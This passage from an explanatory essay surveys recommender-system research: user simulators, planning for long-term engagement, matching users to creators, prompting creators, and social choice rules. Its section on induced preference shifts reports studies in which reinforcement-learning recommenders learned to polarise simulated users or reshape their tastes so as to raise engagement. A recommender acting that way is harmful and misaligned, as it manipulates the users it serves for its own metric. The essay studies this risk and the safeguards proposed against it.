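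The drawback is that the system can't react while it holds a strategy. Mladenov and colleagues proved that holding each action for k steps reduces long-term value by at most 2kL/(1 − γ), where L is the most that an action's value can change in one step. When users change slowly, L is small and so is the loss. A more flexible version applies an artificial penalty each time the system changes strategy, so it can still switch when there is a lot to gain.

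In simulations with noisy estimates of satisfaction, holding actions fixed at best nearly doubled the results. The penalty for switching helped less, and setting it too high made results worse. These tests used only the chocolate-and-kale model and a variant in which items range between the two extremes, so they don't show how much a real platform would gain.

*Latent Bandits Revisited* (Hong, Kveton and colleagues, 2020), which Boutilier also co-wrote, covers a simpler case in which users' responses in each hidden state are already known and the system only has to infer which state a user is in.

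### Simulated users

No platform can try every plan on real people for months, so researchers rely heavily on simulated users. Boutilier's group built a simulator called RecSim and used it to develop SlateQ. A researcher using RecSim specifies the items, the users' interests and latent states, how users choose from a slate, and how each item changes them (Mladenov and Hsu, *RecSim*, 2019). Its 2021 successor, RecSim NG, simulates several kinds of agents at once, including creators, who might leave the platform if they get too little attention.

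Such a simulation can show whether a method works if users behave as assumed, and how badly it does when one assumption is wrong, but not how people actually behave. Mladenov and Hsu write that faithfully reproducing every element of user behaviour is not an explicit goal of RecSim. *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) describes the user models in both tools, and in several similar ones, as "overly simplistic".

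Language models can produce much richer simulated users, who talk to a recommender in ordinary words. *ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026), another paper Boutilier co-wrote, examines how realistic these users are. The researchers collected 4,146 conversations in which 897 paid participants shopped for clothes with a chatbot. The chatbot was helpful in about 80% of the tasks and deliberately confusing in the rest. After each task, participants rated how they had felt at every turn.

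The researchers then built three simulators. One had only written instructions, one was also given similar human conversations, and the third was trained on the human data. A classifier could tell human from simulated conversations with 99% accuracy, and a simple program that used single words and pairs of words reached 92%. But the two simulators that used human data responded more realistically to a chatbot unlike the one in their examples. When their examples came only from the helpful chatbot and they were tested with the confusing one, they expressed more frustration and accepted fewer recommendations, as people did.

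Satisfaction is also hard to judge from a conversation. A language model's guesses correlated at only about 0.17 with the shoppers' own ratings of their satisfaction, and human observers did no better, at 0.16. The model's guesses and the observers' agreed with each other much more, at 0.58. A platform that checked its language model against outside raters could therefore conclude that it was measuring satisfaction well, even if the model and the raters were both misjudging how users felt.

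Researchers often want to simulate a particular kind of user, such as a frustrated one. A common method is to label complete conversations by how they went, then train a simulator to imitate the users given the label. *Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, including Boutilier, 2026) proves that this method biases the simulator whenever the label depends on what the system in those conversations did.

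In their example, a recommender can offer one of two items. Users buy the first 80% of the time and the second 20% of the time. The old system offered each equally often, so half of its conversations ended in a purchase, and a simulator trained with "purchase" as the label learns that rate. If a new system always offers the first item, its true success rate is 80%, but its simulated rate is still 50%, which is 0.625 times the true rate. In longer conversations, each turn multiplies the estimate by another such factor, so the error compounds.

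The researchers also proved that the variance of the error can grow geometrically with the length of the conversation when the new system differs from the old one. In their shopping tests, the total number of words written by simulated users varied 1.8 times as much as the total for real people in two-turn conversations, and 7.2 times as much in conversations of six or more turns.

They propose labelling only traits that users had before the conversation, or updating the user's state at each turn based on what has happened so far. They also suggest telling the simulator how the new system behaves. Combining the last two methods kept the variance within 7% of the human level. Updating the state alone worked less well on a set of general chatbot conversations, where 21% of the simulated users' requests were highly detailed, compared with 11.5% of real users'.

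*Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) reports a different bias. Language models simulating users tend to revert to acting as helpful assistants, and users who are too cooperative inflate the measured performance of the systems they test. The conversations in ConvApparel also average fewer than four turns, so even a simulator that reproduced them perfectly would reveal little about how a user changes over months.

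### Could planning change what users want?

A recommender that can raise a user's satisfaction can also change the user's tastes, and some tastes are easier to serve than others. If political outrage reliably keeps people watching, a system that maximises long-term engagement can increase it by making them more interested in outrage. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues point out in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) that standard engagement metrics don't measure such changes. A system could replace a user's preferences entirely and still score well, as long as the user stayed engaged.

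This possibility already exists in the SlateQ simulation, where watching an item usually strengthens one of the user's existing interests. SlateQ could do better by steering users towards high-quality topics. That seems harmless when quality prolongs sessions, but the same method would steer users towards outrage if outrage prolonged sessions.

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) tested this with simulated readers of political content. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm consistently learned to polarise the readers with its early recommendations, which made its later ones more successful. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, reinforcement learning drove users' preferences towards a single point. A myopic system, which did not plan ahead, did the same to a lesser degree, so giving up planning would not remove the problem. The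 simulated users in *SimUSER* (2025) were language models. They tended to rate action and horror films more highly after seeing only those genres for a while.

All of this evidence depends on assumptions about how people change, which either researchers wrote down or a language model absorbed from text. There is also some evidence from real people. In the six-month trial on Facebook, Reddit and X, changes to the feeds slightly reduced users' hostility to the other political party, so feeds can affect attitudes. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a large randomised experiment in which a platform ran a temporary campaign to promote a social good. The recommender learned from users' behaviour during the campaign, and engagement remained higher after it ended, which shows a lasting feedback loop between users and a recommender. But the researchers attribute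 this lasting effect mainly to the system adapting to its users, and neither experiment shows a planner learning to manipulate people.

Carroll and colleagues propose that platforms predict such shifts before launching a system. They train a model on past behaviour to estimate how preferences would change under the new recommender, then compare this with a "safe" change, such as the one random recommendations would cause. For each item a user picks, they calculate how much the user would value it with the new preferences and with the safe ones. If the values are 0.9 and 0.3, the item adds 0.6 to a penalty. In their simulation, reinforcement learning scored 35% worse on the resulting measure than the myopic system, which scored 40% worse than a system trained to avoid the penalty.

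This safeguard can't distinguish manipulation from education. Someone who discovers a love of jazz through good recommendations may drift further from the safe path than someone who gets hooked on gossip. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will penalise some harmless systems. Kasirzadeh and Evans are more pessimistic. They found safeguards designed for similar problems insufficient and concluded that safe systems would probably need a fundamentally different design.

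### Can long-term engagement stand for welfare?

The best argument for making long-term engagement the goal is that people can leave. A user who feels worse after every visit will probably come less often, so planning months ahead favors recommendations that users are less likely to regret. Ie and colleagues argue similarly that long-term engagement reflects "some form of user satisfaction".

Planning for long-term engagement benefits users only if dissatisfaction changes their behaviour. Suppose one person watches for an hour a day and regrets half of it, while another watches for 30 minutes and regrets none. If neither ever leaves, long-term engagement is higher for the first person, however many months the system looks ahead. Anwar and Hardt have studied this gap between what tempts people and what serves them. Recommenders can exploit it by steering people to engaging but unsatisfying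 options, according to the summary of their work in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026). Long-term engagement is therefore a better guide than the next click when users have good alternatives and notice what harms them, but a poor one when they return out of habit.

SlateQ can maximise rewards other than engagement, since its equations work with any reward that depends on the picked item. A platform could instead use predicted survey answers as the reward. But users whose tastes the system had changed might sincerely report that they were satisfied. A planner would also have more ways than a myopic system to exploit errors in the predictions, because it could steer users into states where the predictions are too high.

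## How should a recommender balance the interests of all its users and creators?

Planning for each user separately ignores that users share the same creators. A creator who attracts too few users may give up, so a recommendation to one user can affect what others can see later.

*Optimizing Long-term Social Welfare in Recommender Systems* (Mladenov, Creager and colleagues, 2020), which Boutilier co-wrote, illustrates this with six users and three creators. Each user makes one request per period, and each creator needs two users per period to stay on the platform. A user's utility is 2 minus the distance between their taste and the creator's content. Users 1 and 2 match creator 1 perfectly, user 4 matches creator 2, and user 6 matches creator 3. User 3 is almost midway between creators 1 and 2, and gets 1 + ε from creator 1 and 1 − ε from creator 2, where ε is small. User 5 is almost midway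 between creators 2 and 3, and gets 1 + ε and 1 − ε from them respectively.

A myopic system sends each user to their best creator. The total utility is 10 + 2ε in the first period, but creator 3 gets only one user and leaves. User 6 then gets creator 2, whose content is worth nothing to them, and the total falls to 8 + 2ε in every later period. A better policy sends user 3 to creator 2 and user 5 to creator 3. Each of these users loses 2ε, but all three creators stay, so the total stays at 10 − 2ε. The table shows the results for ε = 0.1 and includes a third policy that redirects only user 3, to creator 3.

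| Policy | Users 1, 2 and 4 | User 3 | User 5 | User 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, first period | 2 each | 1.1 | 1.1 | 2 | 10.2 |
| Myopic, later periods | 2 each | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0 | 8.2 |
| Redirect users 3 and 5 | 2 each | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2 | 9.8 |
| Redirect user 3 only | 2 each | 0 | 1.1 | 2 | 9.1 |

The best policy subsidises creators, but only because users benefit from having them around. Creators' own interests don't count towards the total.

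### Finding the best match

Let π(u, c) be the share of user u's requests that the system sends to creator c, r(u, c) the utility of that match, and ν(c) the audience that creator c needs. If each user makes one request per period, the problem is to

maximise Σ π(u, c) r(u, c), summed over all users and creators,

subject to Σ π(u, c) ≥ ν(c), summed over all users, for every creator c the system uses.

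The system maximises total user utility while ensuring that every creator it recommends gets a large enough audience to stay. Each user's shares must also add up to 1. The model assumes that the same requests arrive every period, so the system can solve the problem once and repeat the solution. Another plan might do better for a while but not in the long run.

Choosing which creators to keep is the hard part, because 50 creators allow more than 10¹⁵ combinations. Mladenov and colleagues give each creator a variable y(c), which is 1 if the system keeps the creator and 0 if it doesn't. Letting y(c) take any value between 0 and 1 turns the task into a linear program, which computers can solve quickly, and the team then rounds the results to 0 or 1. They also considered adding creators one at a time for as long as total utility rises, a method guaranteed to reach at least 1/e (about 37%) of the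 best possible total. They chose rounding because it ran faster and did at least as well in early tests.

They first simulated 50 creators and several thousand users. In the "skewed" version, popular topics had many users and niche topics had a few loyal ones. Utility was the negative of the distance between user and creator, so the highest possible utility was zero.

| Data | Method | Average welfare | Surviving creators |
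|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Myopic | −2.41 | 43.8 |
| Uniform | Linear programming | −1.23 | 48.0 |
| Skewed | Myopic | −5.68 | 34.4 |
| Skewed | Linear programming | −3.40 | 42.0 |

The team also built simulations from MovieLens ratings, treating 250 films as the creators, and from Twitter follower data, using 300 popular accounts. In both, the new method kept more creators and raised users' average utility. But most creators had to leave regardless of what the system recommended. In the MovieLens simulation, 1,000 users each made one request per period, and each film needed ten requests to stay, so at most 100 films could remain.

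The gains came partly from giving some of the best-served users less utility than they had under the myopic system. When the system instead chose creators by lottery, with better matches more likely to be picked, users did worse than under the myopic system.

Subsidies hurt individual users less when a user's first good recommendation matters much more than later ones. In a test where each recommendation in a period counted a tenth as much as the one before, linear programming raised average welfare from 13.5 to 18.0. It also cut the largest regret of any user, measured against a system built for that user alone, from 10.2 to 7.2.

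### The all-knowing, all-powerful, benevolent recommender

Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz (2023), in *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems*, argue that platforms should approach such problems as mechanism design, which means designing rules that lead self-interested people with private information to a good joint outcome. They show what makes this hard by imagining an ideal recommender and then removing its abilities.

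In the ideal case, a recommender has complete information about each user's utility for every item, including items nobody has made yet, and tastes never change. If the set of items were also fixed, the recommender could simply give each user their favourite. Real systems have to learn users' utilities, and tastes change.

The idealized recommender can also make any creator produce anything. Its task then resembles choosing where to build a fixed number of warehouses so that customers live close to one. But real creators decide for themselves what to make, based on their own skills, costs and beliefs about what will succeed.

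Finally, it is benevolent, in the sense that it maximises the total match between users and items. Boutilier and his co-authors think even this goal is wrong, because it ignores how utility is distributed and what creators want, and treats a single match as the user's whole experience. They joke that a music service that followed it would play each user's favourite song forever.

Classical mechanism design often asks people to state their preferences in full and uses payments to keep them honest. Nobody can state preferences over millions of videos, and many content platforms can't charge or pay people for their answers. Online advertising is an exception, because advertisers bid money and auctions work well there.

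Creators also know much less about demand than the platform does. A creator with few viewers often can't tell whether few people want that kind of content, their own work isn't good enough, or too many others make the same thing. The platform usually can, and it can also estimate demand for content that doesn't exist yet.

### Prompting creators

Prasad, Mladenov and Boutilier (2023), in *Content Prompting*, propose that platforms use this knowledge to guide creators. A prompt suggests a kind of content and promises a minimum audience for it. In their model, creators make whatever has the highest product of their believed skill and their expected audience. If a creator's trust in the platform is λ, between 0 and 1, a prompt changes the expected audience to

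(1 − λ) × old expectation + λ × promised audience

For example, suppose a creator makes cooking videos with a skill of 0.8 and an audience of 100, for a value of 80. They think they would have a skill of 0.5 at gardening videos and an audience of 60, for a value of 30. The platform knows the true figures are 0.7 and 200, for a value of 140. To make gardening look as good as cooking, it has to raise the creator's expected audience to 160. If the creator trusts it fully, a promise of 160 is enough, and the platform can keep it. If the creator's trust is only 0.5, the platform would have to promise 260, which it can't deliver.

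The platform therefore builds trust first, by making accurate promises about the creator's current content. Once the creator has tried gardening and seen the results, they have reason to continue without more prompting. Prasad and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, this approach reliably leads a single creator to the best content for users, if a promise can persuade them to try it. If it can't, the platform may need intermediate steps. For instance, success with snorkelling videos might convince a creator that they could make scuba videos.

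Prompting many creators is harder, because the platform can't promise the same audience to everyone. In simulations with 5 to 10 creators and 50 to 100 users, the best joint plan increased average user utility by 3% to 11% compared with a system that adapted its recommendations but sent no prompts. Adapting the recommendations added much more, 18% to 62% over a fixed matching. The method is far from practical use. With 10 creators, 100 users and 50 kinds of content, a leading commercial solver found no workable plan in 12 hours.

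### Total utility, the worst-off and regret

All these methods need a social choice function to combine people's utilities. Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz discuss three kinds, and the six-user example shows how they differ.

Maximizing total utility means redirecting users 3 and 5. This policy also ranks above the others in the table under a worst-off rule, which compares policies by the utility of their least fortunate user, because its lowest utility is 0.9 instead of 0. But if users can take turns, another policy ranks higher under the worst-off rule. Each period, the system sends one of users 1, 2 and 3 to creator 2, choosing user 3 half the time and the others a quarter of the time each. It also sends either user 4 or user 5 to creator 3, with equal chances. Every creator still gets two users, and the lowest average utility rises to 1.0, but the total drops to 8.0, which is less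 than under the myopic system.

A regret-limited rule maximises the total but caps or penalises the largest regret of any user. Redirecting users 3 and 5 gives each of them a regret of 0.2, while taking turns gives user 4 an average regret of 1.0. With a cap of 0.2, the rule redirects users 3 and 5.

Mladenov and colleagues give another example, in which limiting regret changes the answer. Nine users each get a small benefit, ε, from a creator who needs ten users to stay viable. The system can save that creator by redirecting a tenth user, who loses 8ε. A rule that maximizes total utility would do this, since the total rises by ε, but a rule that minimizes the largest regret would not, because the tenth user would lose eight times as much as any of the others gains.

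### What rankings leave out

A system might try to avoid measuring utilities by asking people only to rank their options, but Arrow's theorem limits how those rankings can be combined. With three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a collective ranking and meet three conditions: if everyone prefers A to B, the group must too; the group's ranking of A and B must depend only on how people rank those two; and no single person may dictate the result. Majority voting fails because it can produce a cycle. If three people rank the options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

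Boutilier and colleagues conclude that looking for a universal social choice function is pointless, but Arrow's theorem covers only rules based on rankings. It doesn't rule out a total-utility rule, which meets all three conditions if one person's utilities are comparable with another's. People can still reject that rule on ethical grounds.

Rankings also don't show how strongly people feel. If the six users voted on whether to redirect users 3 and 5 or let creator 3 leave, users 3 and 5 would vote against redirecting, user 6 would vote for it, and the others wouldn't care. The proposal would lose two votes to one, although user 6 would gain 2 and users 3 and 5 would lose only 0.2 each.

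In *Optimal social choice functions* (2015), Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues studied how large this loss can be. They measured it by distortion, the total utility of the best option divided by that of the chosen option, in the worst case consistent with the rankings. Suppose 100 people choose among ten options, half rank A first, half rank B first, and the rule picks A. The first group might value every option at 0.1, while the second values B at 1 and everything else at 0. A then has a total utility of 5, an eleventh of B's 55. Tossing a coin between A and B would give 30 on average.

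The researchers proved that with m options, even the best randomised rule has a distortion of at least √m/3 for some sets of rankings. They also found a randomised rule whose distortion is never much higher than this. A simpler rule that is nearly as good gives an option 1 point for each first place, ½ for each second place, ⅓ for each third place, and so on. Half the time it picks an option uniformly at random, and otherwise it picks one with probability proportional to its points.

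These results assume that each person's utilities add up to 1. *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (2022) explains that without a limit like this, the worst-case loss grows in proportion to the number of options under any rule. The average loss is much smaller, and was very low for good scoring rules on simulated and real data. If everyone's utilities are independent and uniformly random, the best possible rule on average is the Borda count, which gives m − 1 points for first place, m − 2 for second and so on, where m is the number of options.

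A click also reveals more about which item a user prefers than about how strongly they prefer it, so a platform that wants to add up its users' utilities needs richer evidence, such as surveys or preference elicitation.

### Does the approach survive realistic conditions?

The matching method assumes that the platform knows what every user wants and that tastes stay fixed. Mladenov and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions are unrealistic. Mistakes about what users want are likely to be worst for people with unusual interests, the same people the method is supposed to help. The paper suggests aiming for somewhat larger audiences than creators need, as a safety margin, and deliberately exploring users' interests. It leaves changing tastes to future work.

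Creators may also act strategically, which is a harder problem. In the six-user example, suppose creator 1 falsely claims to need three users. Six users can no longer satisfy all three creators, and the best remaining option is to drop creator 3. Creator 1 gains a user, and total utility falls from 9.8 to 8.2. Boutilier and colleagues point out that creators have a reason to exaggerate, but not too much, because one who claims to need too large an audience may get none. A creator might also ignore a prompt, hoping a rival will move instead. The researchers propose modelling creators' incentives in more detail, but don't offer a solution.

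Other researchers have since studied creators who respond to the platform's rules. In *Optimal Contest Beyond Convexity* (2026), creators decide how much to spend on quality, so the recommendation policy affects how good the content is as well as who sees it. *Lower Bias, Higher Welfare* (2025) uses simulations to examine how competition among creators changes the best way to predict users' tastes. *Content Creation with Spillovers* (2026) studies creators whose work also improves the work of others. It proposes rewards that don't depend on beating rivals, and proves that they lead to a stable outcome. But finding the best of these rewards is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast on every large case, and even getting close is hard. These models fill a gap in Boutilier's work, but they suggest that a complete solution may be too hard to compute, so platforms will probably have to settle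 for approximations.

Adding up utilities also requires a common scale. If the system recorded user 6's utilities at a tenth of their true size, saving creator 3 would appear to bring a gain of 0.2 and a loss of 0.4, so the system would not save the creator. Boutilier and colleagues acknowledged in 2015 that standard utility theory gives little basis for comparing different people's utilities, but argued that they are roughly comparable in many commercial settings. Giving everyone the same number of points, as they did, is a workable convention, but it treats someone who barely cares about any of the options as if they cared as much as everyone else.

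The six-user example leaves out the platform's own revenue. In *Recommender Ecosystems*, a shorter version of their position paper, Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz (2024) suggest counting the platform as one more participant. They recognise a conflict of interest, since the platform also designs the rules, and say that the social choice function may need constraints. Such constraints are a weak safeguard if the platform can change them whenever they become expensive.

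Evidence from real platforms is also missing. Mladenov's and Prasad's teams tested their methods only in simulations, and the 2023 position paper says that few, if any, large platforms optimise across all users and creators in this way.

### Who should choose the rule?

Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz call choosing a social choice function "the elephant in the room". They argue that writing one down at least forces designers to state which trade-offs they accept, instead of leaving them to chance. The function could also include goals for society, such as having people with different politics see some of the same news. They recommend simulations and other tools to show what each function would do in practice, since even its designers would struggle to predict its effects.

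But the authors ask, without answering, who should help shape the function and who should have the final say. The people affected have conflicting interests, and a platform can't settle the matter by adding up their utilities, because they also disagree about whether to add them up.
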